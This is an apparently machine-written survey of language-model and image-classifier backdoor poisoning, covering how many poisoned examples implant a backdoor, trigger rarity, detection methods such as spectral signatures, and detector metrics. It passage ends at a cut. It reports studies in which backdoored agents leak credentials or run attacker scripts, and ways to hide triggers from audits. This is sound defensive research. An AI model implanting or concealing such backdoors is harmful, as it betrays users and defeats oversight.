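# Finding poisoned training examples when backdoor triggers are rare

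## Backdoors, rare triggers and the search for poisoned examples

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a specific trigger. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects. An attacker can implant a backdoor without touching the model, by adding a small number of poisoned examples to data that somebody else will train on. *Backdoor poisoning attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the attack as one that causes a model to perform a behaviour chosen by the adversary in response to inputs that follow a particular pattern. Anyone training on such data wants to find and remove the poisoned examples, and how hard that is depends a good deal on how few there are.

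Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a simple case. An owner fine-tunes a small language model (trains it further, on a narrower task) to answer questions about capital cities. Users sometimes include a wrong guess in the question, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. In a fraction of the training examples, an attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user's guess. After training, the model corrects a user who thinks Quito is the capital of Peru, but agrees if the phrase comes first. The phrase is the trigger, and the altered question-and-answer pairs are the poisoned examples. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. In Khilar's experiments, this rate is close to 100% for a working backdoor, while accuracy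 on questions without the phrase stays at about 88%.

Triggers can take many forms besides odd phrases. The earliest demonstrations, in 2017, attacked image classifiers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes one in which a sunflower pattern on a stop sign made the model classify it as a speed limit sign. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models whose triggers include the word "pls", a Gen-Z writing style and the mention of a particular person.

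In a training set of *n* examples, the poison count *k* is the number of poisoned examples and the poison rate ε is their share, so *k* = ε*n*. Guo and colleagues define the rate both for the whole training set and for each class, meaning all the examples with the same label. If 10 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, the overall rate is 0.1%, but if all ten share a label that only 1,000 examples have, the rate within that class is 1%. Searching one class at a time is therefore easier than the overall rate suggests.

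### What "rare" can mean

"Rare" can describe three quantities that vary separately: how often the trigger appears in ordinary use or testing, the number of poisoned examples (the poison count), and their share of the training data (the poison rate). "Pls" is a common word, so a backdoor triggered by it would activate in ordinary use however few examples implanted it. An attacker could also use thousands of poisoned examples to implant a trigger phrase that no user will ever type. As a dataset grows, a fixed poison count becomes a lower poison rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents sufficed for language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data.

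Behavioural testing is likely to miss a rare trigger. If a share *q* of queries contains the trigger, the chance that *m* independent test queries all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*m*. With one triggered query in a million and a test set of 1,000, that chance is 99.9%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed models at billions of queries a day. At the same trigger rate, a billion queries would contain the trigger about a thousand times. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents that call software tools, the trigger was a date, and standard benchmarks missed the backdoor because they average over ordinary use.

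Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from small tests by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolating from the riskiest few. This works when risk rises gradually from one query to the next. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, the method probably has little to extrapolate from, because queries without the phrase may show no raised risk.

Guessing the trigger phrase is generally infeasible. The main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are about 6 × 10^18 possible sequences of that length. Hughes and colleagues recovered triggers wherever the backdoor was effective by inserting candidate strings into prompts and ranking them by attack success rate, but they had put the true trigger in their pool of about 24,000 candidates. Three methods that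 used gradients to search for a trigger from scratch never recovered the true trigger.

An auditor who knows what kind of backdoor to look for can still miss it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that favour one politician, but only when the user already showed extreme views that would serve that politician. They applied five questioning techniques, with 30 completions for each technique and model. Detection was 0% in every case where the auditor did not know the politician, even if the auditor knew the condition that triggered the behaviour. When the auditor did know the politician, the best technique reached 17% on one model.

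Inspecting the model's weights might avoid these problems. Khilar compared the weights of fine-tuned models with those of the models they came from, using a statistic to rank tokens. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The models were small, and Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion parameters. An attacker who knew the statistic and penalised it during training hid the trigger from this method in all eight models tried, without weakening the backdoor.

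Searching the training data offers a better chance of finding the poison, because the trigger and the unwanted response usually appear together there *k* times, however rarely anyone types the trigger later. Lamerton and Roger had a language model read 100 random training conversations from each of several datasets and rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. At a poison rate of 12.5%, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. These samples are tiny, and the poisoned conversations encouraged violence, which a reader can recognise without knowing the trigger. A poisoned answer that names the wrong capital would be harder to spot. The trigger itself is also sometimes missing from the data. Some of the backdoors in *ToxScreen* respond to the name "Joe Biden", though the training examples contained only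 related phrases such as "POTUS Joe".

### What the searcher has to work with

Guo and colleagues sort defences by whether they examine the inputs to a finished model, the model itself or the training set. Only someone with access to the training set can look for poisoned examples. An outside auditor of an openly published model often lacks that access, as does a developer whose attacker has deleted the evidence. For these cases, *ToxScreen* tests trigger recovery instead. For those who do have the training set, the choice of method depends on what else they have.

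A searcher who has only the data can read examples, search them for odd strings or have a language model rate them. Training a fresh model on the suspect data makes other methods possible. CUBE, for example, trains a small encoder on the data and then clusters the examples by the encoder's representations of them. This training takes a modest amount of compute for a fine-tuning set but may be infeasible for a pretraining corpus.

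A searcher who has the data and a model can examine the model's representation of each example, which is the vector of internal activations it produces at a chosen layer. Examples that the model treats alike tend to have similar representations. The covariance of a set of representations is a matrix that records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, and it can be used to calculate how widely the set spreads in any direction. The spectral signatures method searches for a direction in which a group of poisoned examples increases that spread. Activation clustering divides the representations into groups and checks whether one of them consists of poisoned examples. Both methods need a model that has already learned from the suspect data, or at least one that represents poisoned and clean examples differently.

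Other methods in this position use gradients. An example's gradient gives, for each of the model's parameters, the rate at which the model's error on that example changes as the parameter changes. Training adjusts the parameters in the opposite direction, so the gradient describes how training on the example would change the model. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes each example's gradient at the model's output layer and derives a suspicion score from its shape. The method needs only the starting model, so it can filter the data before training on it begins. Such per-example scores do not require the poisoned examples to form a group, which could matter a great deal when there are few of them.

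Once someone has observed the bad behaviour, they can use training-data attribution, which starts from a particular input and output and ranks the training examples by how much each contributed to that output. Influence functions use gradients and an estimate of the curvature of the model's error to approximate the effect of giving one example more or less weight in training. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares representations and the gradients of representations instead. Removing examples and retraining is the most direct way to measure their effect, but it requires the original training procedure, enough computing power for repeated runs and usually a known bad behaviour to test for after each one.

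*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes this work as tracing a successful attack back to its cause, so the defender needs an attack that has already worked. If a trigger is rare enough to escape testing, the defender has no query to trace until somebody encounters the backdoor in use. Attribution is therefore mostly a tool for after an incident, unless an auditor has found the trigger by other means.

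### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give every example a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that are flagged. Recall matters because, as Zhao and colleagues warn, even a small number of leftover poisoned examples may preserve the backdoor. When precision is low, the searcher spends time reading clean examples, or loses clean data by deleting everything flagged.

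Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the area under it (ROC-AUC, or AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. For a random ranking, it is about equal to the poison rate.

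Suppose a detector scores 10,000 examples, 10 of which are poisoned. The numbers of clean examples ranked above each poisoned one, starting with the highest-scoring, are 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 80, 100, 150, 200 and 355. Of the 99,900 pairs of one poisoned and one clean example, 1,000 are therefore in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.99.

| Examples flagged | Poisoned | Clean | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
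|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 23 | 3 | 20 | 30% | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| 55 | 5 | 50 | 50% | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| 158 | 8 | 150 | 80% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| 365 | 10 | 355 | 100% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

Precision never gets above 17% at any threshold, and the AUPRC is 0.09, because clean examples far outnumber poisoned ones. With poison rate ε, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, precision is ε*r* / (ε*r* + (1 − ε)*f*), so even when *f* is small, false positives outnumber the detected poisoned examples if ε is smaller still. At a poison rate of 10%, the default in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the same 80% recall and 1.5% false-positive rate would give a precision of 86% instead of 5%. Guo and colleagues say a good detector should catch nearly all poisoned examples and pass nearly all clean ones. The last row of the table comes close to that standard, catching 100% of poisoned examples and passing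 96.4% of clean ones, but only about one in 37 flagged examples is poisoned. The ranking is still useful, because someone who reads the top 365 of the 10,000 examples will find all ten poisoned ones.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the AUPRC is not always a better measure than the AUC when poison is rare. They show that the AUC is 1 minus the average false-positive rate, taken at the scores of the poisoned examples. The AUPRC uses the same false-positive rates but divides each by the share of all examples above that score, which gives mistakes near the top of the ranking far more weight. That suits a searcher who will read only the 50 most suspicious examples. (Attribution papers often report the precision of such a shortlist directly, as "precision@k", where k is the length of the list and not the poison count.)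 For a searcher who has to remove nearly every poisoned example, the lowest-scoring ones matter more, so the false-positive rate at 90% or 100% recall is more useful.

The AUPRC is also unstable with so few poisoned examples. *Resolving power* (2023) notes this weakness for small samples and strong imbalance. If the highest-scoring poisoned example in the table's ranking moved up past the five clean ones above it, the AUPRC would nearly double, from 0.09 to 0.18, while the AUC would still be 0.99.

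## How many poisoned examples it takes to implant a backdoor

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to backdoor a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens. Studies of poisoning have usually expressed the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data, which makes large language models look hard to backdoor because their training sets are so big. For instance, earlier work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used.

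### The pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio meant to get the most out of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each combination at each poison count with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

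The researchers chose a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, because its effect can be measured during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors only become measurable after further training. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so random tokens score very high. They considered the backdoor successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

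The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with perplexity up by more than 200 at the end of training. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens in the smallest model's standard run and 0.00016% in the largest model's. The required poison rate therefore fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the required number of documents stayed the same. A lower poison rate also weakens the covariance signals that group-based detectors use.

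The experiment only shows that the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. If the number needed had risen from 120 to 240 as models grew, it would still have looked constant. The training runs provide some finer evidence, since models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

The amount of clean data also grew with model size in the main runs. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset the dilution of the poison by clean data. The half-size and double-size datasets vary the amount of clean data for a given model, but only fourfold.

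### Batches, order and forgetting

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. At each training step, a model processes one batch of examples and updates its parameters. The researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a batch, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate followed the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on.

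When poisoned examples were packed densely into batches, somewhat more of them were needed for the same effect. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, so putting many examples into one update wastes some of them. Poisoned documents scattered through a web crawl will rarely share a batch, so the attacker gets the more efficient arrangement without any effort.

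Another test used three Pythia checkpoints, from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and just before the end. Each was trained further on batches of only poisoned examples, at the same learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the parameters). All three had a strong backdoor after four batches, or about 4,100 examples. The amount of clean data used in earlier training made no visible difference.

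In the Pythia runs, clean training after poisoning slowly weakened the backdoor. The attack success rate started near 100% and declined over at least 1,700 further steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been distributed, but the researchers tested only three arrangements and draw no rule from them. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise, as phrases resembling the trigger sometimes activated it straight after poisoning but soon stopped doing so. Poison that enters early in training may therefore leave a weaker backdoor, but one that a tester is less likely to set off by accident.

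### Fine-tuning and the shape of the relationship

Fine-tuning runs take little compute, so they allowed a wider test of dilution. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Again, success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the language-switching backdoor. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

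They also searched for formulas that fit these results. For the Llama runs, with *k* poisoned examples among *n*, they obtained

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*k*).

As *k* grows, 0.86^*k* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. Solving for *k* shows that the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate grows extremely slowly, with log log *n*. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds ln(ln 100,000 / ln 1,000) / ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4 poisoned examples. The researchers' formula for the Pythia runs does not include dataset size. They caution that many functions fit equally well within the range they tested, and that the result depends on which mathematical operations the search may use. The formula summarises the data well, but it would be a poor basis for a forecast about trillions of tokens.

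The training procedure affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than dataset size did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, raising the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. In the Llama runs, when all the poisoned examples came first, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. When they came last, about 100 were enough but 20 were not, and if the learning rate fell towards zero over the run, poisoned examples at the end failed too. The number needed is therefore nearly constant across dataset sizes only for a given behaviour and training procedure.

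Souly and colleagues also tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, changing language and complying with a request. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and no pretraining run went beyond about 40 tokens per parameter. They did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, but they ran a small simulation by training poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, and for Pythia the simulated training brought it almost to zero. These examples directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, much as safety training does for backdoors that unlock harmful answers. But safety training would not necessarily correct a model that gives a wrong capital city after an odd phrase.

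### Other behaviours need other counts

*SilentCall* reports a much higher number for a more elaborate behaviour. Once the trigger date arrives, the agent carries out the user's request and also makes a second tool call that uploads the user's credentials. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it appeared on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

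Sorting the same runs by poison rate shows no steady pattern. Training implanted the backdoor in 22 of 48 runs with a rate between 25% and 35%, but in only 6 of 17 with a rate between 35% and 45%. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' conclusion that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though over a much narrower range, since the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Every run also made two passes over its data, so larger datasets meant more training updates.

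The 750 figure is a threshold for a reliable backdoor, but a less reliable one can still do harm. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The 23% run counts as a failure, but an agent that leaked credentials on about a quarter of triggered requests would still be useful to an attacker. The final training loss was almost identical across the four runs, so a developer monitoring it would not have noticed the difference.

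Clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors appeared on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 7 of 27 did. Ordinary testing would expose a backdoor that exceeds that 2% rate.

Some behaviours need far fewer examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples gave an average attack success rate of 91%. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that attacks in earlier work often succeeded with tens of examples. Within fine-tuning alone, the number needed ranges from a few dozen to about a thousand.

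More complicated behaviours may well take more poisoned examples to implant, but these studies can't settle the question because they also differ in their models, learning rates, triggers and definitions of success. Souly and colleagues showed that the learning rate alone can change the number needed more than fourfold. Fewer than 250 poisoned examples can therefore be dangerous, and finding 250 in a dataset is not a reason to stop searching.

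### Backdoors that must survive post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the kind of post-training test that was missing. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned only the pretraining data. They then turned the models into agents that issue commands on a computer, using three steps of clean post-training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on tasks that a program can check. When the trigger is present, the backdoored agent issues a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script.

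At a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, the backdoor could survive SFT, DPO and GRPO. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. This lenient measure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. On single attempts, the success rate after GRPO was 50.9%.

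With a string of rare characters as the trigger, the 32-attempt figure after GRPO was only 10.5%. This isn't a clean comparison with the file paths, because those appeared in requests to set up software, where running a remote script is fairly natural, while the rare string accompanied unrelated tasks. Still, the style of the poisoned documents made a large difference with the same trigger and test. Documents that stated the behaviour in ordinary prose reached 92.7%, and imitation conversations that demonstrated it reached 3.2%. A count of poisoned examples is therefore of little use without a description of them.

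This 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller numbers. The table gives their results for the rare-string trigger, with one run per row.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison rate (tokens) | Success within 32 attempts, after GRPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6B | 15B | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6B | 15B | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6B | 15B | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
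| 1.7B | 40B | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7B | 40B | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100B | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4B | 100B | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4B | 100B | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Three more runs with 250 documents and the file-path trigger, one at each model size, also ended at 0.0%. The 1.4% in the table is 14 of 1,000 prompts, and the rate on single attempts was 0.07%. The effect is weak, but the same model never issued the command on those tasks without the trigger.

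The failure at 250 documents is consistent with the earlier result because the tests differed. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish right after pretraining, while this backdoor had to produce a specific command after three further training stages. The poisoned documents here were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 in the earlier study. The run with 2,500 documents is the closest match to the original 250 in total tokens, and it too produced only a weak backdoor.

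The table also doesn't show whether the count or the rate matters here. With the same 50,000 documents, the attack succeeded on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts in the three models, with no pattern by size or dilution. Chance could explain much of this variation, since three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at the 0.1% rate, identical except for their seeds, ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The table's last row shows the highest of those three runs.

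Model size had a clearer effect. With the same data and the file-path trigger at the 0.1% rate, success after GRPO rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, however, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that the largest model kept less of the poison's effect than the smallest. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over its competitor. At a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, this moved the largest model's preferences by 19.0 percentage points and the smallest model's by 18.6. After SFT, 2.6 points remained in the largest model and 7.4 in the smallest. The poison created a general bias rather than a backdoor, since it used no trigger. That may explain the contrast, because clean post-training can correct an opinion that the model expresses all the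 time but seldom affects its response to a trigger that is absent from the post-training data.

Their results before SFT fit the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters. At a fixed poison rate of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The number of poisoned tokens also grew, from about 26,000 to 520,000, because larger models trained on more text.

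### General damage follows the rate

For a model's overall quality, which is a separate matter from whether it has a backdoor, the natural measure of poisoning is the poison rate ε. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) define the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, compared with an otherwise identical model trained on clean data. In their pretraining runs, Δ was roughly *C*ε^*b*, where the exponent *b* was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

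That is odd, because a simple argument gives *b* = 2. If the training objective changes smoothly as poison enters the data, a small poison rate ε moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The error curve is flat at the clean optimum, so this move increases the error only in proportion to ε². A fractional exponent needs some mechanism that is not smooth.

Halder and colleagues propose an explanation based on rare examples. In heavy-tailed data, a few extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. Suppose training effectively caps the influence of any single example. Raising the cap preserves more of the rare signal but also lets poison influence the model more. The best cap depends on the poison rate, which produces a fractional power.

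They solve the problem exactly for a form of linear regression in which the chance of an extreme value larger than *t* falls as *t*^(−α). The damage scales as the poison rate raised to an exponent, which is α/(α + 2) if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, and 2 − 2/α if data is already plentiful relative to the number of features. For α = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poison rate to a tenth reduces the damage about fourfold in the first case and more than twentyfold in the second.

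These results do not predict how many poisoned examples it takes to implant a backdoor. The language-model experiments used higher poison rates than backdoor studies and did not measure attack success. However, the theory helps explain why a backdoored model can perform normally. In either regime, the damage approaches zero as the poison rate does, even if there are enough poisoned examples to implant a backdoor. Hu and colleagues found this at a poison rate of 0.1%, where their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

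### When clean data makes the poison work

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect unless clean data was added. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained only numbers. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the others.

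Longer training does not explain this. The 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect even after as many updates as the full mixture received. Twenty times as many poisoned examples produced at most 4.0% German answers, and replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced 0%.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. In all of them the number task and the name Michael occur together, so the model cannot tell which of the two goes with German, and it tends to attribute the trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name remove the ambiguity. Clarke and colleagues express this in a regression model. With *k* poisoned and *m* clean examples, the share of the trait that carries over to prompts containing the trigger is

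*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*k* + *c*/(*a* + *sm*)),

where *s* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and *a* and *c* are constants that represent the model's resistance to change. With their illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and *k* = 5,000, *L* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching examples. However much clean data is available, *L* cannot exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*k*). This ceiling is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples, 0.25 for 500 and 0.03 for 50.

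So a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed here too. With 100,000 clean examples, the German backdoor needed about 500. More clean data weakened the effect again when the poison rate was so low that a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. The regression model does not capture this reversal.

The German example is unusual because the poison does not display the behaviour it teaches, but the effect also occurred with an ordinary backdoor in an image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch worked on new pictures of those digits with or without extra clean data, but clean data helped the backdoor spread to the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never been poisoned. With the patch, the classifier misread 9.8% of those pictures as 7, and 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures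 of the digits 0 to 4. The other experiments fine-tuned small language models, nearly always by training a small set of added parameters, so it is unknown whether anything similar happens in pretraining.

So if a searcher trains a model only on a suspicious batch of data and sees no bad behaviour, they cannot conclude that the batch is safe to mix with the rest.

### How poison gets into a corpus

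The 250-document figure matters in practice only if an attacker can get that many documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of doing so through comments on public web pages. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comment sections. They replaced existing comments in the archived pages with poison and ran the result through an open data-preparation pipeline. The poison survived text extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that poison aimed at a random page ends up in the corpus. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

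The estimate comes from a simulation with a single filtering pipeline, and real websites may block automated comments. It also treats a page with an injected comment as equivalent to one of the poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues. The comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 commented pages would contain far less poison than 250 of those documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish like that used by Souly and colleagues, but about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language remained. The poison most likely to reach a corpus through comments is therefore a few dozen ordinary-looking words on a page of clean text. A detector that gives each document a single score may well miss them because it averages over the whole page.

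## Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the spectral signatures method, which later studies still compare against. The name refers to the spectrum of the covariance matrix, the list of variances along the matrix's main directions, where poisoned examples leave a trace.

The spectral signatures experiments used image classifiers. The attacker takes images from one class, adds a small mark such as a single coloured pixel, and relabels them as another class, the target. The target class then contains a large group of correctly labelled images and a small group of mislabelled ones.

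### The algorithm

The defender goes through these steps:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset, poison included.
2. Take one label at a time, and compute the representation *h*ᵢ of each of the *n* examples with that label, at a layer near the output.
3. Subtract the average representation *h̄* from each one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix *M*.
4. Find the top right singular vector *v* of *M*, which is the direction in which the representations spread out most.
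5. Give each example the suspicion score τᵢ = ((*h*ᵢ − *h̄*) · *v*)², the square of its projection onto that direction.
6. Delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones.
7. When every label is done, train a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

The first step deliberately trains a backdoored model because training makes the poison visible. The mark alone predicts a marked image's label, so training favors a strong representation of the mark. When Tran and colleagues tried the method on raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Even with learned representations, the choice of direction mattered. In a plot of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, projections onto *v* separated the two groups, but the lengths of the representations overlapped substantially.

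The defender has to supply the upper bound on the poison count used in the sixth step, because the scores only rank the examples and the algorithm doesn't estimate how many are poisoned or whether any are. If the defender assumes at most 250 in a dataset with ten classes, the algorithm deletes 375 examples from each class, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are clean if the assumption is right. The algorithm deletes the same number even if the dataset contains no poison. If the attacker put 1,000 poisoned examples in one class, at least 625 of them survive.

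### Why poison shows up in the covariance

Let ε be the poison rate within one class. The clean representations have mean μ_D and covariance Σ_D, and the poisoned ones have mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W. Let Δ = μ_D − μ_W. The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ_D + εμ_W. Up to sign, it differs from the clean mean by εΔ and from the poisoned mean by (1 − ε)Δ.

Measured around the mixture's mean, the clean group therefore has a spread of Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ, and the poisoned group has a spread of Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. The matrix ΔΔᵀ has all its variance along Δ. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives ΔΔᵀ a coefficient of (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)², which simplifies to ε(1 − ε). The covariance of the mixture is then

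Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms average the spread within each group. The third comes from the difference between the group means and adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² in the direction of Δ. For small ε this is about ε‖Δ‖², so the signal is proportional to the poison rate for a fixed distance between the means. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works when the means are far enough apart, and the required distance grows as ε falls.

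A two-dimensional example shows how the method can fail. Suppose clean representations are centred on (0, 0) and poisoned ones on (0, 10), both with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. The horizontal variance of the combined data is always 4, and the vertical variance is 1 + 100ε(1 − ε). The algorithm picks whichever direction has the larger variance.

| Poison rate | Vertical variance | Direction chosen | Average score, poisoned | Average score, clean |
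|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10.00 | vertical | 82.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 5.75 | vertical | 91.3 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 3.91 | horizontal | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 1.99 | horizontal | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Below a poisoning rate of about 3.1%, natural horizontal variation exceeds the vertical variation that the poison creates. The scores then no longer help distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, even though the two groups are as far apart as before. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the chosen direction usually shifts more gradually than in this example.

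The formula agrees well with measurements from the 2018 experiments. In one experiment, adding images of cars with a brown pixel, labeled "cat", raised the top singular value of the cat class from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second only from 892 to 1,031. The class mean moved by 7.34. Since the mean moves by ε‖Δ‖, the two group means were about 81 apart if the attack used 500 images, as in the paper's plots. The square of the top singular value is *n* times the variance along the top direction, or about 3.5 million. The gap between the group means contributes *n*ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², or about 3.0 million, which is roughly five-sixths of that total.

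### The CIFAR-10 results

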